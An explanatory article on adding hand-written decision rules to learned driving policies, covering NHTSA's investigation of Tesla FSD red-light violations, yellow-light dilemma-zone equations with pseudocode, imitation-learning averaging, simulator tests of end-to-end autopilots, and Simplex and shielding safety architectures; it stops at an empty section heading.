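# Adding hand-written decision rules to learned policies to correct specific faults

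## What does it mean to add a rule to a learned policy?

Adding a hand-written rule to a learned policy is a way to fix one specific fault in a trained system without changing the rest of it. Suppose a self-driving car drives well but occasionally runs a red light. Its engineers could retrain the model, or they could leave it alone and write a short piece of ordinary code that makes the decision only at red lights. The second repair is harder to get right than to describe, because the car then has two sources of commands, built in different ways, and the engineers must decide which one controls the brakes.

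### Policies, rules and predicates

In robotics and machine learning, a *policy* is whatever maps a system's observations to its actions. For a car, the observations include camera images and its own speed, and the actions are steering and acceleration, or a planned path for the next few seconds. A *learned policy* is a trained model that does this mapping, usually a neural network. Such a network is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In symbols, a = π_θ(o), where the policy π with parameters θ turns an observation o into an action a. A training procedure adjusts θ until the actions come out well by some measure, so nobody writes down what the car should do at a crossing.

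In *imitation learning*, engineers record people driving, pairing each observation with what the driver did. Training reduces the average difference between the policy's actions and the driver's. The policy picks up the drivers' habits, including bad ones, and gets little practice in situations that careful drivers rarely enter. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and a scoring function gives it a numerical reward after each step, such as a small positive one for progress or a large negative one for a collision. Training raises the total reward the policy can expect over a whole drive. Developers often use imitation learning first, then reinforcement learning.

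A *hand-written rule* also maps inputs to a decision, but engineers write the mapping themselves, specifying the inputs, the formula and the output. One example is "If the light is red and the car is behind the stop line, do not cross the line." Anyone can read the rule and work out its output in a given case, which nobody can do by reading a neural network's parameters.

The yes-or-no facts that a rule reads are its *predicates*. The rule just given has two, "the light is red" and "the car is behind the stop line". Predicates seldom come from a formula. A camera delivers pixels, and another neural network normally turns them into "the light for this lane is red". A hand-written rule in a car therefore tends to depend on a learned component, and an incorrect predicate value will usually produce a wrong decision even if the rule is sound.

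The predicate is especially hard to obtain with an *end-to-end policy*, a learned policy in which one trained network turns sensor input into a planned path or control command. Such a network may not contain any quantity that an engineer could identify as "the light is red". To add a rule about red lights, the engineer must then train the network to report the colour as an extra output, or run a separate detector beside it.

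### A narrow fault: Tesla and the red lights

Rules of this sort suit only some faults. The suitable kind is *narrow misbehavior*, a repeated fault confined to a situation that can be described in advance, in a system that otherwise works. Three tests pick it out:

1. Engineers can describe the situation in advance. Otherwise they have no way to write the condition under which the rule applies.
2. They can state the right action. Otherwise the rule has nothing to put in place of the policy's action.
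3. The system's behavior elsewhere is acceptable. Otherwise a repair in one place leaves an unfit system on the road.

The complaint that a car "drives too aggressively" is too vague to identify the situations where a rule should apply. Merging into dense traffic is easy enough to describe, but the right action is hard to specify in a rule because the right moment to move depends on what several other drivers are about to do.

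Running a red light seems to be a clear example of a fault that a hand-written rule could correct. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver, who remains responsible for the car. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged, including running red lights. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles.

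Only some of these reports concern red lights. Eighteen complaints and one media report allege that a car failed to stop fully at a red light, stay stopped, or detect and display the signal correctly. Six further reports, from crash notifications that manufacturers must file, describe cars that entered an intersection on red and collided with other vehicles; four of those crashes caused injuries. The other reports mostly concern cars that entered opposing lanes or went straight on from a turn lane. By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), there were 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash notifications and 4 media reports. NHTSA had not yet confirmed these alleged violations.

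On the first test the red-light fault does well. Few situations in driving have a more exact description, and several of the incidents took place at one and the same intersection, in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think that the problem might be repeatable. It does well on the second too, since traffic law states the action: stay behind the line until the light changes, with a few exceptions such as a permitted right turn. (A yellow light is harder, because there the right action depends on the car's speed and its distance from the line.)

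The third test is open to dispute. *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina about the 2.88 million cars under investigation, says Tesla reported that FSD had covered more than 10 billion miles by May 2026, with one major collision per 5.3 million miles, a better record than the average human driver's. Critics answered that many of those miles were on easy roads such as highways, so comparing them with all human driving is misleading. The wrong-way and turn-lane reports also count against Tesla here, and in its December letter NHTSA extended its definition of the alleged defect to include violations at railroad crossings. Even a perfect red-light rule would address only one describable part of what the agency is investigating.

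The filings also don't establish the technical cause. Some complainants said the car showed the wrong signal color on its screen, which would be a fault of perception. In some of the crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the intersection. The software might have recognized the red light and made a bad decision anyway, but it might also have lost track of the light or matched the car to a green signal meant for another lane. NHTSA asked Tesla to set out, for each crash, what the system perceived, whether the perception was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data, and what the system planned to do. The agency also asked Tesla to explain the failure mechanism, so the question was evidently still open in December 2025.

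Whether a rule would help depends on whether the fault lies in perception or in the decision. A rule for red lights can correct a bad decision, but not if it relies on perception that has the color wrong. It is also unclear how much hand-written code FSD already applies at intersections. In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to explain how a feature called "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" works. As for repairs, NHTSA understood that Tesla had "taken action" at the Joppa intersection but did not describe the action. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that Tesla released an FSD software update in the week the investigation became public, but did not connect the update to the red lights.

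The investigation has moved slowly since. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, extended the deadline for most answers to 23 February, after Tesla explained that it still had to review 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day. A second NHTSA memo with the same title (2026), from March, extended the deadline to 13 April for the answers on Tesla's tests and analyses and on the changes it had made to the software. On 2 September 2026, Sina reported that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and that no recall had been ordered.

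In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a different FSD investigation, into how the software copes with glare, fog and other poor visibility, to an engineering analysis. The traffic-violation case continued separately, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. In the visibility case, by Sina's account, the software failed to detect in time that its cameras' view was impaired. A rule for poor visibility would need that fact as a predicate.

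### The five steps of a graft

A *graft* is a hand-written rule attached to a trained policy to govern one kind of decision. Its code runs alongside the policy many times a second, following the same steps each time.

1. *Read the predicates.* The code collects the facts it needs: the light for this lane is red, the front of the car is behind the stop line, the route goes straight ahead. It may need measured quantities too, such as speed and distance to the line.
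2. *Test the trigger condition.* This is the test that decides whether the rule applies at this moment. If the light is green, or there is no light, the pass ends here and the policy's action goes through untouched.
3. *Compute the rule's decision.* For a red light and a stationary car this is trivial: hold. For a yellow light it takes a small calculation.
4. *Override or leave alone.* The code compares the rule's decision with the action that the policy proposes. If they agree, nothing changes. If they conflict, the rule's output replaces the policy's, and that occasion is an *override*.
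5. *Return control.* Once the trigger condition no longer holds, the policy's actions pass through again.

The car takes the rule's action, r(p), when the trigger condition c(p) is true and the policy's proposed action, π_θ(o), conflicts with r(p), where p is the set of predicates and measurements. Otherwise, the car takes π_θ(o), as before.

A car has stopped two meters short of the line at a red light, and the policy proposes a path that would put it eight meters further on in three seconds. The trigger condition is met and the rule's decision is to hold. Because the proposed path crosses the line, the code replaces it with one that keeps the car where it is. Half a second later the policy may propose the same thing, and the code will override it again. When the light turns green, the trigger condition is no longer met, and the next proposed path goes to the steering and the motor unaltered.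 The rule does not change θ, so the policy is as likely as before to propose entering on red, and the car would do so if someone removed the rule.

Comparing the rule's action with the policy's before overriding, as in the fourth step, keeps the smooth driving that the policy learned in training wherever the two agree. If the policy stops properly at 99 red lights out of 100, the rule intervenes only once. A rule can also act on the policy's inputs or on a set of candidate paths, for example, and engineers choose between these arrangements according to how much of the policy's inner workings they can access. The fifth step matters because the policy resumes from a position that the rule created, and the training data may have contained few positions like it.

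### Neighboring methods

Three other ways of using written rules resemble a graft, and the differences decide what an engineer can promise about the result.

In a fully rule-based system, hand-written code makes every decision, so its authors have to foresee every situation or supply a sensible default for the ones they didn't foresee. The author of a rule added to a learned policy needs to foresee only one situation and relies on the policy for the rest. The rule therefore has to do much less, but wherever it doesn't apply, the system is only as good as the policy.

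Engineers can also use a rule only during training. They might subtract a large penalty from the reward each time the simulated car crosses the line on red, or remove from the recordings every drive in which a person did so. The rule affects the policy's parameters but is not included in the finished system. The trained policy has a tendency to follow the rule, often a strong one, but no code checks whether it does so in a given situation while the car is driving.

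A written instruction also differs from a graft. The operator of a language model, a system trained to produce text, may instruct it never to delete a file without asking first. That instruction becomes part of the model's input, along with the rest of the conversation, and the model may or may not follow it. A graft does not depend on the policy's compliance, because its code determines the final command. It can still fail because of a false predicate or a badly chosen trigger condition.

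### From layered robots to end-to-end driving

The idea of adding control on top of a working system without changing that system is older than modern machine learning. Its best-known statement is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1986 paper, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*. Most robot designers at the time built systems that sensed the world, modeled it, planned, and then acted, in that order. Brooks instead stacked layers that each added a complete behavior. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another sent it to explore places it could see in the distance. Brooks debugged each layer and then left it unaltered. A higher layer took control by *suppression*, which meant replacing a signal inside the layer below with its own for a fixed period. The lower layer kept running during that time, and its original signal flowed again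 when the period ended.

Brooks's layered design already includes both override and return of control, but people designed every layer, so none was learned. Its upper layers gave the robot new abilities, whereas a graft usually removes an unwanted behavior.

For a long time, driving software consisted largely of hand-written rules. Stanford University's entry in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through a mock town, chose its behavior with a finite-state machine, a set of hand-defined modes such as driving forward, waiting at a stop sign and crossing an intersection, with written conditions for switching between them. Learned driving had existed on a small scale since the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to steer a van from camera and laser images. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), by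 Bojarski and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia, extended this approach with a larger network that turned the image from a single front camera directly into a steering command. The network learned from recordings of human drivers and could follow a road, but it could not change lanes or turn from one road into another.

Tesla brought the approach to customers' cars with version 12 of FSD, released widely in early 2024. The release notes described a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of written code. An engineer who finds a fault in written code can look for the lines responsible and change them, but an end-to-end network has no such lines. A graft restores one small piece of written code where the learned behavior has gone wrong.

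The federal investigation, PE25012, does not by itself show that end-to-end driving caused the cars to run red lights. It covers software that Tesla labeled "Beta" as well as the later "Supervised" versions, so it includes cars from before and after the change to end-to-end driving. NHTSA has asked Tesla which version each car was running at the time of its incident.

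## What rule settles the stop-or-go decision at a yellow light?

Whether a car should stop or go at a yellow light depends on its speed and its distance from the intersection. In *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) showed that a badly timed yellow can leave a driver too close to stop safely or comfortably, yet too far away to get through before red. They wanted to know how long the yellow should last, but their two inequalities, one for stopping and one for clearing the intersection, also give a driverless car a rule for deciding whether to stop or go.

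### Two distances

Let v be the car's speed when the yellow appears and x the distance from its front bumper to the stop line. The driver takes a time δ to react, and the car covers vδ in that time. Then the driver brakes at a constant rate a. The speed falls evenly from v to zero over v/a seconds, so the average speed while braking is v/2 and the braking distance is v²/(2a). The car can stop before the line if

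x ≥ vδ + v²/(2a).

If the driver carries on at constant speed instead, and the yellow lasts Y seconds, the car covers vY before the light turns red. It enters the intersection in time if

x ≤ vY.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph), the driver's reaction time is 1 s, the car brakes at 3 m/s² and the yellow lasts 3.5 s. The car needs 20 + 66.7 = 86.7 m to stop, and it can cover 70 m during the yellow. Between 70 and 86.7 m from the line, in the *type I dilemma zone*, it can neither stop before the line nor reach it before the light turns red. A driver who is 75 m away when the light turns yellow and keeps going would reach the line after 3.75 s, which is 0.25 s into the red.

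The zone disappears when the two distances are equal, at Y = δ + v/(2a), which is 4.33 s for this car. With a longer yellow, the distances overlap and there is an *option zone*, a stretch from which the car can either stop or go.

A computer-controlled car can react faster than a person, and its engineers may allow firmer braking. The table shows how these differences affect the zones at 20 m/s.

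| Reaction time | Braking | Yellow | Can stop from | Can go from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3 m/s² | 3.5 s | 86.7 m or more | 70 m or less | type I zone, 70–86.7 m |
| 1 s | 3 m/s² | 4.33 s | 86.7 m or more | 86.7 m or less | no zone |
| 0.3 s | 3 m/s² | 3.5 s | 72.7 m or more | 70 m or less | type I zone, 70–72.7 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 3.5 s | 56 m or more | 70 m or less | option zone, 56–70 m |

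Quicker reactions alone shrink the dilemma zone from 16.7 m to 2.7 m. Adding firmer braking replaces the dilemma zone with a 14 m option zone, where stopping and going both satisfy the inequalities, so the engineers have to add a preference for one of them.

Local law may supply the rule. The Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, which most European countries follow, requires drivers to stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so safely. Most US states let a driver enter at any time during the yellow, which leaves the choice open. Stopping is safer if the yellow might be shorter than the value the car uses, while going is safer if the driver behind is following closely and expects the car to continue.

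The value of a is also partly a choice. The figure of 3 m/s² represents comfortable braking, which is below the maximum the tires can deliver. Even at the near edge of the dilemma zone, 70 m from the line, the driver with a one-second reaction time could stop by braking at 4 m/s². The US Federal Highway Administration's *VASTO* (2015), a simulation study of yellow-light driving, uses 3.72 m/s² as the comfortable rate. With that value, the 16.7 m zone in the example shrinks to less than 4 m. So a car in a type I zone can usually stop, though less comfortably and with a higher risk of being hit from behind.

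A car can also avoid the zone by arriving more slowly. Rearranging the condition on Y shows that there is no type I zone at or below a speed of v = 2a(Y − δ). This speed is 15 m/s for the human driver in the example and 19.2 m/s for the car that reacts in 0.3 s, so slowing by less than 1 m/s on the approach would be enough for that car. Speeding can create a dilemma zone. At 25 m/s, the 4.33 s yellow that suits a 20 m/s road leaves one from 108 to 129 m. *Dilemma Zone*, a 2024 survey by Wei, Qin and colleagues, cites a finding that the 85th-percentile speed at the start of yellow often exceeds the posted limit.

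### Clearing the whole intersection

The going condition above only asks that the car *enter* before red. Gazis and his colleagues asked for more: the car should pass completely through before the red begins. If the intersection is W meters wide and the car L meters long, the condition becomes

x ≤ vY − W − L.

With a 20 m intersection and a 5 m car, the going distance in the first example drops from 70 m to 45 m. The type I zone then runs from 45 to 86.7 m, and removing it requires a yellow light lasting δ + v/(2a) + (W + L)/v = 5.58 s.

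Many signals instead provide the extra time with an *all-red* interval after the yellow, when every direction has a red light and cars already in the intersection can leave. A car may then go if it enters before red and leaves before the cross traffic gets a green. In the example, an all-red interval of 1.25 s covers the car's remaining 25 m, so the simpler test, x ≤ vY, is enough again. Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996), in *A review of the yellow interval dilemma*, called this division into yellow and all-red redundant. The division does matter for the car's rule, because whether entry is legal usually depends on when the car enters, while the danger of a collision depends on when it leaves.

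The stricter condition can also create a dilemma for slow cars. Liu and colleagues confirmed that the 1960 formula removes the dilemma for a car at the speed limit. But a driver below the limit may still be in a dilemma zone, and can then clear the intersection only by accelerating toward the limit or beyond it. This happens because the term (W + L)/v grows as v falls. With a 5.58 s yellow, the example car has no type I zone between 7.5 and 20 m/s, but at 5 m/s it has one from about 3 to 9 m before the line.

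Some versions of the model let the driver speed up. The formula in Wei and colleagues' survey adds ½a₂(Y − δ₂)² to the going distance, where a₂ is a comfortable acceleration and δ₂ is the time taken to begin it. If the example car accelerates at 2 m/s² after one second, it gains about 6 m of going distance and is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when the yellow ends. A hand-written rule is better without this term, because the gain is small and often speeding up for yellow lights would be a new fault.

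### The rule in full

The complete rule needs the two inequalities, a preference for the option zone, a choice for the type I zone, and a memory. In the pseudocode below, `a` is comfortable braking and `a_hard` is the hardest braking the engineers will accept for a traffic signal.

```
decision = NONE                      # kept from one pass to the next

on every pass:
    if the light is green, or the car has cleared the intersection:
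        decision = NONE
        return NO OVERRIDE

    T = yellow time left             # 0 if the light is red
    can_go        = x <= v*T
    can_stop      = x >= v*δ + v²/(2*a)
    can_stop_hard = x >= v*δ + v²/(2*a_hard)

    if decision is NONE:
        if can_stop and can_go:   decision = PREFERENCE   # option zone
        else if can_go:           decision = GO
        else if can_stop:         decision = STOP
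        else if can_stop_hard:    decision = STOP         # type I zone
        else:                     decision = GO           # too late to stop

    else if decision is GO and x > 0 and not can_go and can_stop_hard:
        decision = STOP              # traffic ahead has slowed the car

    return decision
```

If there is an all-red interval of R seconds, `can_go` also requires x + W + L ≤ v(T + R).

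GO means only that the car does not brake for the signal. It still brakes for a pedestrian, or for a queue that would strand it in the intersection. The last branch of the first group, "too late to stop", should rarely apply, because with `a_hard` at 6 m/s² and a one-second reaction, the example car can stop from 53 m or farther and can go from anywhere nearer than 70 m. The branch matters when the car detects the light late, or when x, v or Y is wrong.

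The rule fails without its memory of the first decision. Suppose the car in the last row of the table is 60 m from the line when the light turns yellow, in the option zone, and the preference is STOP. It reacts after 0.3 s and brakes at 4 m/s². One second into the yellow, it is moving at 17.2 m/s with 41 m to go, and it needs 37 m to stop. If the code recomputes the decision at this point, the stopping formula adds a new reaction time, although the brakes are already on, and gives 42.1 m. The rule therefore wrongly rules out stopping. It still allows going, because 17.2 m/s for the remaining 2.5 s covers 43 m, so the output changes to GO. If the brakes take 0.3 s to release, the car is by then 36 m from the line at 16 m/s with 2.2 s of yellow left. At that speed it covers only 35.2 m in the time left, so it enters on red.

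The rule keeps its first decision, with one exception. The pseudocode lets a car switch from GO to STOP if it has lost speed and can no longer make the light. It never allows a switch from STOP to GO before the light is green. In practice, the first `can_go` test should use a slightly shortened yellow, because otherwise a small measurement error at the edge of the zone could trigger the exception immediately.

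### Where drivers disagree

The 1960 model describes what a car can do at a yellow light, but not how drivers' choices vary. In 1978, Zegeer and Deen proposed a second kind of dilemma zone based on observed behavior, as described in *VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026). This *type II dilemma zone* is the stretch of road where between 10% and 90% of drivers stop. Closer to the stop line almost everyone goes, and farther away almost everyone stops.

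Later researchers measured this zone in travel time to the line. Bonneson and colleagues placed it from 5.5 to 2.5 s away, and Rakha and colleagues widened it to a range of 5.5 to 1.5 s to cover drivers of all ages and both sexes. At 20 m/s, the 5.5 to 2.5 s zone runs from 110 m to 50 m before the line. It contains the whole type I zone of the first example, and it remains even when the yellow is long enough to remove that type I zone. Wei and colleagues' survey cites a report that longer yellows confuse drivers and widen the zone in which they disagree.

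To find the boundaries, researchers record many approaches, noting each car's speed and distance at the start of yellow and whether it stopped. They then fit a curve for the probability of stopping. The usual choice is *logistic regression*, which in its simplest form is

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁t)),

where t is the travel time to the line. The fitting procedure chooses b₀ and b₁ to make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. A curve that passes through 10% at 2.5 s and 90% at 5.5 s has b₁ ≈ 1.46 and crosses 50% at 4.0 s. For a car at 20 m/s, that midpoint lies 80 m from the line. Real models add further terms, such as speed, vehicle type and the driver's age.

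Many factors are candidates for those terms. The survey lists findings that rain moves the zone, that drivers are less inclined to stop at peak hours, and that older drivers have a wider zone that lies closer to the line. In the Federal Highway Administration's study, three of the four groups of drivers responded more to their surroundings (a pedestrian countdown, a red-light camera, the car in the next lane) than to their own speed and distance. It concluded that a model based mainly on speed and distance would not be enough to explain these drivers' decisions.

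Drivers also differ from one another. In *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) put four volunteers in a driving simulator for 30 runs each. Every run began between 5.5 and 2.5 s from the line, and the drivers pressed a button to record "stop" or "go". One driver chose "go" in 70% of the runs, another in 23%, and the other two in 50%. Each driver took on average between 0.8 and 1.0 s of yellow to decide, close to the one second in the worked example. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict each decision. Adding information about the individual driver improved its accuracy by 3.7% to 12.6% over a generic version, and by 16.8% to 21.6% over logistic regression. Four drivers are too few to estimate how much drivers in general differ.

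*VISTA-DZ* takes personalization further, using 961 simulator approaches by 20 drivers and 172 approaches by six drivers in real cars under controlled conditions. For each simulator driver, the software plots speed against distance for past approaches on one chart. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, uses the chart and some summary statistics to write a description of the driver's habits, such as how hard and how consistently the person brakes. A second network turns the description into 384 numbers. The predictor combines these with the car's distance, speed and acceleration over the three seconds before the yellow, and estimates both the decision and when the driver commits to it.

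The network was right in 93.26% of cases in the simulator. When Wei and colleagues left one driver at a time out of the training data, the mean accuracy for the missing drivers was 90.22%. That is a good result for drivers the network was not trained on, although the method still used each driver's earlier approaches to build a profile. Combining simulator and real data gave the most reliable predictions for real cars.

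### Predicting a driver and deciding for a car

These models all estimate what a particular driver will do at a yellow light, not what the driver should do. The simulator driver who chose "go" most often also ran the red light in 53% of the runs, counting stops with the car over the line. A model that predicted this driver perfectly would reproduce every one of those violations. An accuracy of 93% measures agreement with people, and a car could reach it while still committing clear traffic violations.

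A model that predicts what drivers do at a yellow light needs different inputs from a rule that decides whether the car should stop. The presence of a red-light camera belongs in the model because it changes what drivers do, but not in the rule, because it doesn't affect whether the car can stop.

Predicting what drivers will do is still useful. A traffic signal could hold its green a little longer if an approaching driver seems likely to run the red, and a driver-assistance system could warn such a driver in time. An automated car might also predict whether the driver behind it intends to go through on the same yellow. In the option zone, where the car can safely stop or go, that prediction would be a sensible basis for choosing between them.

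### Why copying drivers can fail

A policy trained by imitation learning predicts what a driver would do and uses that prediction as its decision. At a yellow light, this can produce an action that hardly any driver would choose.

A car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 80 m from the line when the light turns yellow for 4.33 s. If it keeps going, it reaches the line after 4.0 s, before red. If it brakes at 3 m/s² with a computer's fast reactions, it stops in less than 73 m. Both actions are fine, and on the curve fitted above, half of all drivers take each. Suppose the training recordings contain many such approaches, half with no braking and half with braking at 3 m/s², and nothing in the camera image or the speed distinguishes the two groups. The policy then has to output the same braking value for both.

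If training minimizes the squared error, that number is the average. A policy that always outputs 0 or always outputs 3 has a mean squared error of 4.5 on these recordings, while one that always outputs 1.5 has the lowest possible error, 2.25. Both recorded actions are safe, but a car that brakes at 1.5 m/s² from 80 m crosses the line after 4.9 s, more than half a second into the red, at 12.6 m/s (about 45 km/h).

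The policy produces a new output many times a second, so it can still change course, but the compromise uses up its options. After two seconds of half-braking, the car is doing 17 m/s with 43 m to go and 2.33 s of yellow left. At that speed it can cover just under 40 m before red, and stopping at 3 m/s² would take 48 m. Half-braking has put the car in a type I dilemma zone at an intersection that had none when the light changed. Few drivers in the recordings would have been in that position, so the policy has little to copy there.

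Real recordings are less clear-cut than this, and drivers hedge too. According to Wei and colleagues' survey, 70% of the cars that run a yellow are slowing down as they cross the line. Any clue to the driver's intention also helps reduce the ambiguity. If the policy took the driver's identity as an input, as *VISTA-DZ* does, that would remove some of it, but not all, because two of the four simulator drivers chose "go" exactly half the time.

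The risk is greatest for policies that output a single value or path and learn by squared error, such as Nvidia's 2016 steering network. Training on absolute error, as many later driving policies do, does not remove the risk. In the example above, every output between 0 and 3 has the same absolute error, so training does not push the policy away from the middle.

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) that leading policies in the CARLA driving simulator slow down by averaging over several possible futures when they predict the car's next positions, and that this contributed to their high scores. Braking partway is reasonable in most traffic, such as when a pedestrian might step out. At a yellow light, it can be worse than either stopping or driving through.

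Several newer designs avoid averaging "stop" and "go". VADv2, a 2024 driving policy, assigns a probability to each of several thousand candidate paths and picks from them, so "stop" and "go" can both score highly while the paths in between score low. DiffusionDrive, from the same year, starts from a small set of typical paths and refines each into a separate proposal. Reinforcement learning avoids the average through whatever penalty the reward includes for half-braking into a red light. But a policy that picks a new path on every pass can still choose "stop" now and "go" half a second later, so it needs the same memory as the hand-written rule.

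### Four learned autopilots at the lights

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested how end-to-end policies behave at a yellow light in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*. Their method, critical configuration testing (CCTest), places a simulated car in situations where a safe action exists but leaves little margin for error, so any failure is the autopilot's fault. They had earlier applied it to four modular autopilots, which have separate components for perception and planning, in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024).

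Their conditions for traffic lights closely resemble the 1960 ones. The car may stop if it can brake before the line. It may go if it can enter the intersection before red, leave before the cross traffic gets a green, and brake in time for any stationary car beyond the intersection. They used braking and acceleration distances that they had measured for each autopilot instead of the formula v²/(2a). The yellow lasted 3 s, the all-red interval 2 s, and the intersection was 20 m across. Each run began when the light turned yellow, with the car at its exact braking distance from the line, either stationary or moving at 4 m/s. They varied the position of the stationary car ahead and ran every case five times.

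Li and colleagues found four different patterns:

- **InterFuser** crossed safely in every run at 4 m/s. From a standstill it also crossed safely, except when the car ahead stood almost at the exit, where it failed to clear in time.
- **MILE** crossed safely at 4 m/s unless the car ahead blocked the exit completely. From a standstill its results varied between repeats of the same case: sometimes it cleared the intersection and sometimes it was still inside when the cross traffic got its green.
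- **Transfuser** always stopped. Its top speed is 4 m/s, too slow to cross 20 m in the five seconds available, so this was the right decision.
- **LMDrive** failed at both speeds. From a standstill it did not clear in time, and at 4 m/s it turned right when its route went straight on.

InterFuser and MILE seem to do well at the yellow light, but this may be because their policies don't respond to red lights. When the researchers showed the same two autopilots a light that was already red, both drove through it, whether they started from a standstill or at 4 m/s. The yellow-light test could not reveal this by itself, because going was a correct choice for these two cars in most of its cases. Three of the four modular autopilots both stopped safely and crossed safely in the yellow-light cases, but none of the four end-to-end ones did.

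These tests provide little evidence about averaging. The autopilots' top speeds were only 4 to 6.5 m/s, and at 4 m/s the braking distance is about 2 m, so the car has almost no room to hesitate. The researchers warn that such low speeds can hide faults. We can't infer from these results how the same policies would handle a yellow light at 20 m/s from 80 m away.

The same study ran the four autopilots on longer simulated routes from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark. On each autopilot's worst set of routes, LMDrive committed 2.89 traffic-light violations per kilometer, MILE 1.71, InterFuser 0.69 and Transfuser 0.21. InterFuser was also too cautious, usually halting in the middle of the road well before the junction and sitting through several cycles of the light. Most of the violations happened when the light had already been red for a while. To prevent those, the car needs only a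 rule to stay behind the line on red and doesn't have to calculate stopping distances.

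## How is a rule attached to a trained policy?

Engineers can attach a rule for red lights to a driving policy in several ways. The rule can take control from the policy, forbid some of its actions, correct each command, choose among several proposed paths, or specify which maneuver the policy performs. The choice determines how much the policy still decides and what engineers can prove about the car.

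### Switching to a simpler controller

The oldest of these designs, the *Simplex architecture*, did not originally involve learning. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes it as running two controllers side by side: one that performs well but is too complex to verify, and a simpler one that performs worse but that engineers can prove keeps the system safe. A monitor measures the system's state and passes on the complex controller's commands as long as the simple controller could still take over safely. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup that uses the control laws of the older 747.

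The states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe form its *recovery region*. The monitor has to switch before the system reaches the edge of that region, because the complex controller keeps acting until the next check. For example, a car approaching a red light at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop if the simple controller brakes at 4 m/s². If the policy driving the car accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check, 0.1 s later, the car covers 2 m and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 51.5 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch while at least 53.5 m remain.

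The monitor receives the measured state and both controllers' commands, and passes one of the commands on unchanged. This keeps the car safe whatever the policy does, provided the car starts inside the recovery region, the measurements are correct, and the brakes and road surface are as good as the proof assumes. The proof therefore holds for a neural network of any size.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan et al., 2020) applied the idea to learned controllers. It added a test for handing control back to the network, which needs some margin to keep control from switching back and forth. It also used the occasions when the simple controller took over to retrain the network while the system ran. An engineer who wants to add a rule without changing the policy has to leave out the retraining.

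*A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) simulates a car turning left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. A small neural network sets the throttle, and ordinary controllers steer and brake. An emergency-braking rule switches from throttle to brake if it detects that the two vehicles would otherwise collide where their paths cross. The network lost reward during training whenever the rule activated, so training favored driving that didn't trigger the rule. A policy trained before the rule was written would not have been trained to avoid triggering it.

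The monitor can also fail, for instance when it is itself a neural network. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, has presented a switching design for that case, using lane detection as the example. A primary system estimates where the lane is, a guardian checks whether the estimate is valid, and a fallback provides another estimate if the guardian rejects the first. Suppose each of the three fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others. The final estimate is wrong only if at least two of them fail, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability of a wrong estimate is at most 3ε². If each part fails once in a thousand times, the whole system fails at most three times in a million. But parts that share a camera are unlikely to fail independently, and if the same glare makes all three fail, the system fails as often as each part does.

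### Removing forbidden actions

*Shielding* removes the actions that would break a written requirement and lets the policy choose among the rest, whereas switching replaces the policy's whole command. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shielding in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018).

The engineers write the requirement in *temporal logic*, which extends ordinary yes-or-no logic with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". They also supply a coarse model of the environment that lists which states can follow each action. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks the worst outcome the model allows. The algorithm computes the set of states from which the controller can ensure the requirement is never broken. While the system runs, the shield permits an action only if every possible outcome stays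 inside that set.

The shield has to look ahead because an action that breaks no rule can still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 28.1 m to stop. If it is 30 m from a red light and holds its speed for another half second, it breaks no rule in that time, but it then has only 22.5 m left and can no longer stop before the line. The shield therefore forbids both holding speed and accelerating, so the policy can only brake.

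A shield can be placed before the policy, where it gives the policy a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces any forbidden choice with a permitted one. It can operate during training, deployment, or both. In each case, the system never breaks the requirement as long as it starts in the safe set and the model of the environment includes everything the environment can do. If the model leaves out wet roads, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

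The size of the model limits the method. With 100 distances, 30 speeds and three light colors, the red-light problem has 9,000 states. Adding one other car, with 100 positions and 30 speeds, raises that to 27 million. Shields of this kind are better suited to policies that choose from a small set of distinct actions, such as "brake", "hold" and "accelerate", than to policies that can output any steering angle.

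### Replacing a command with the nearest permitted one

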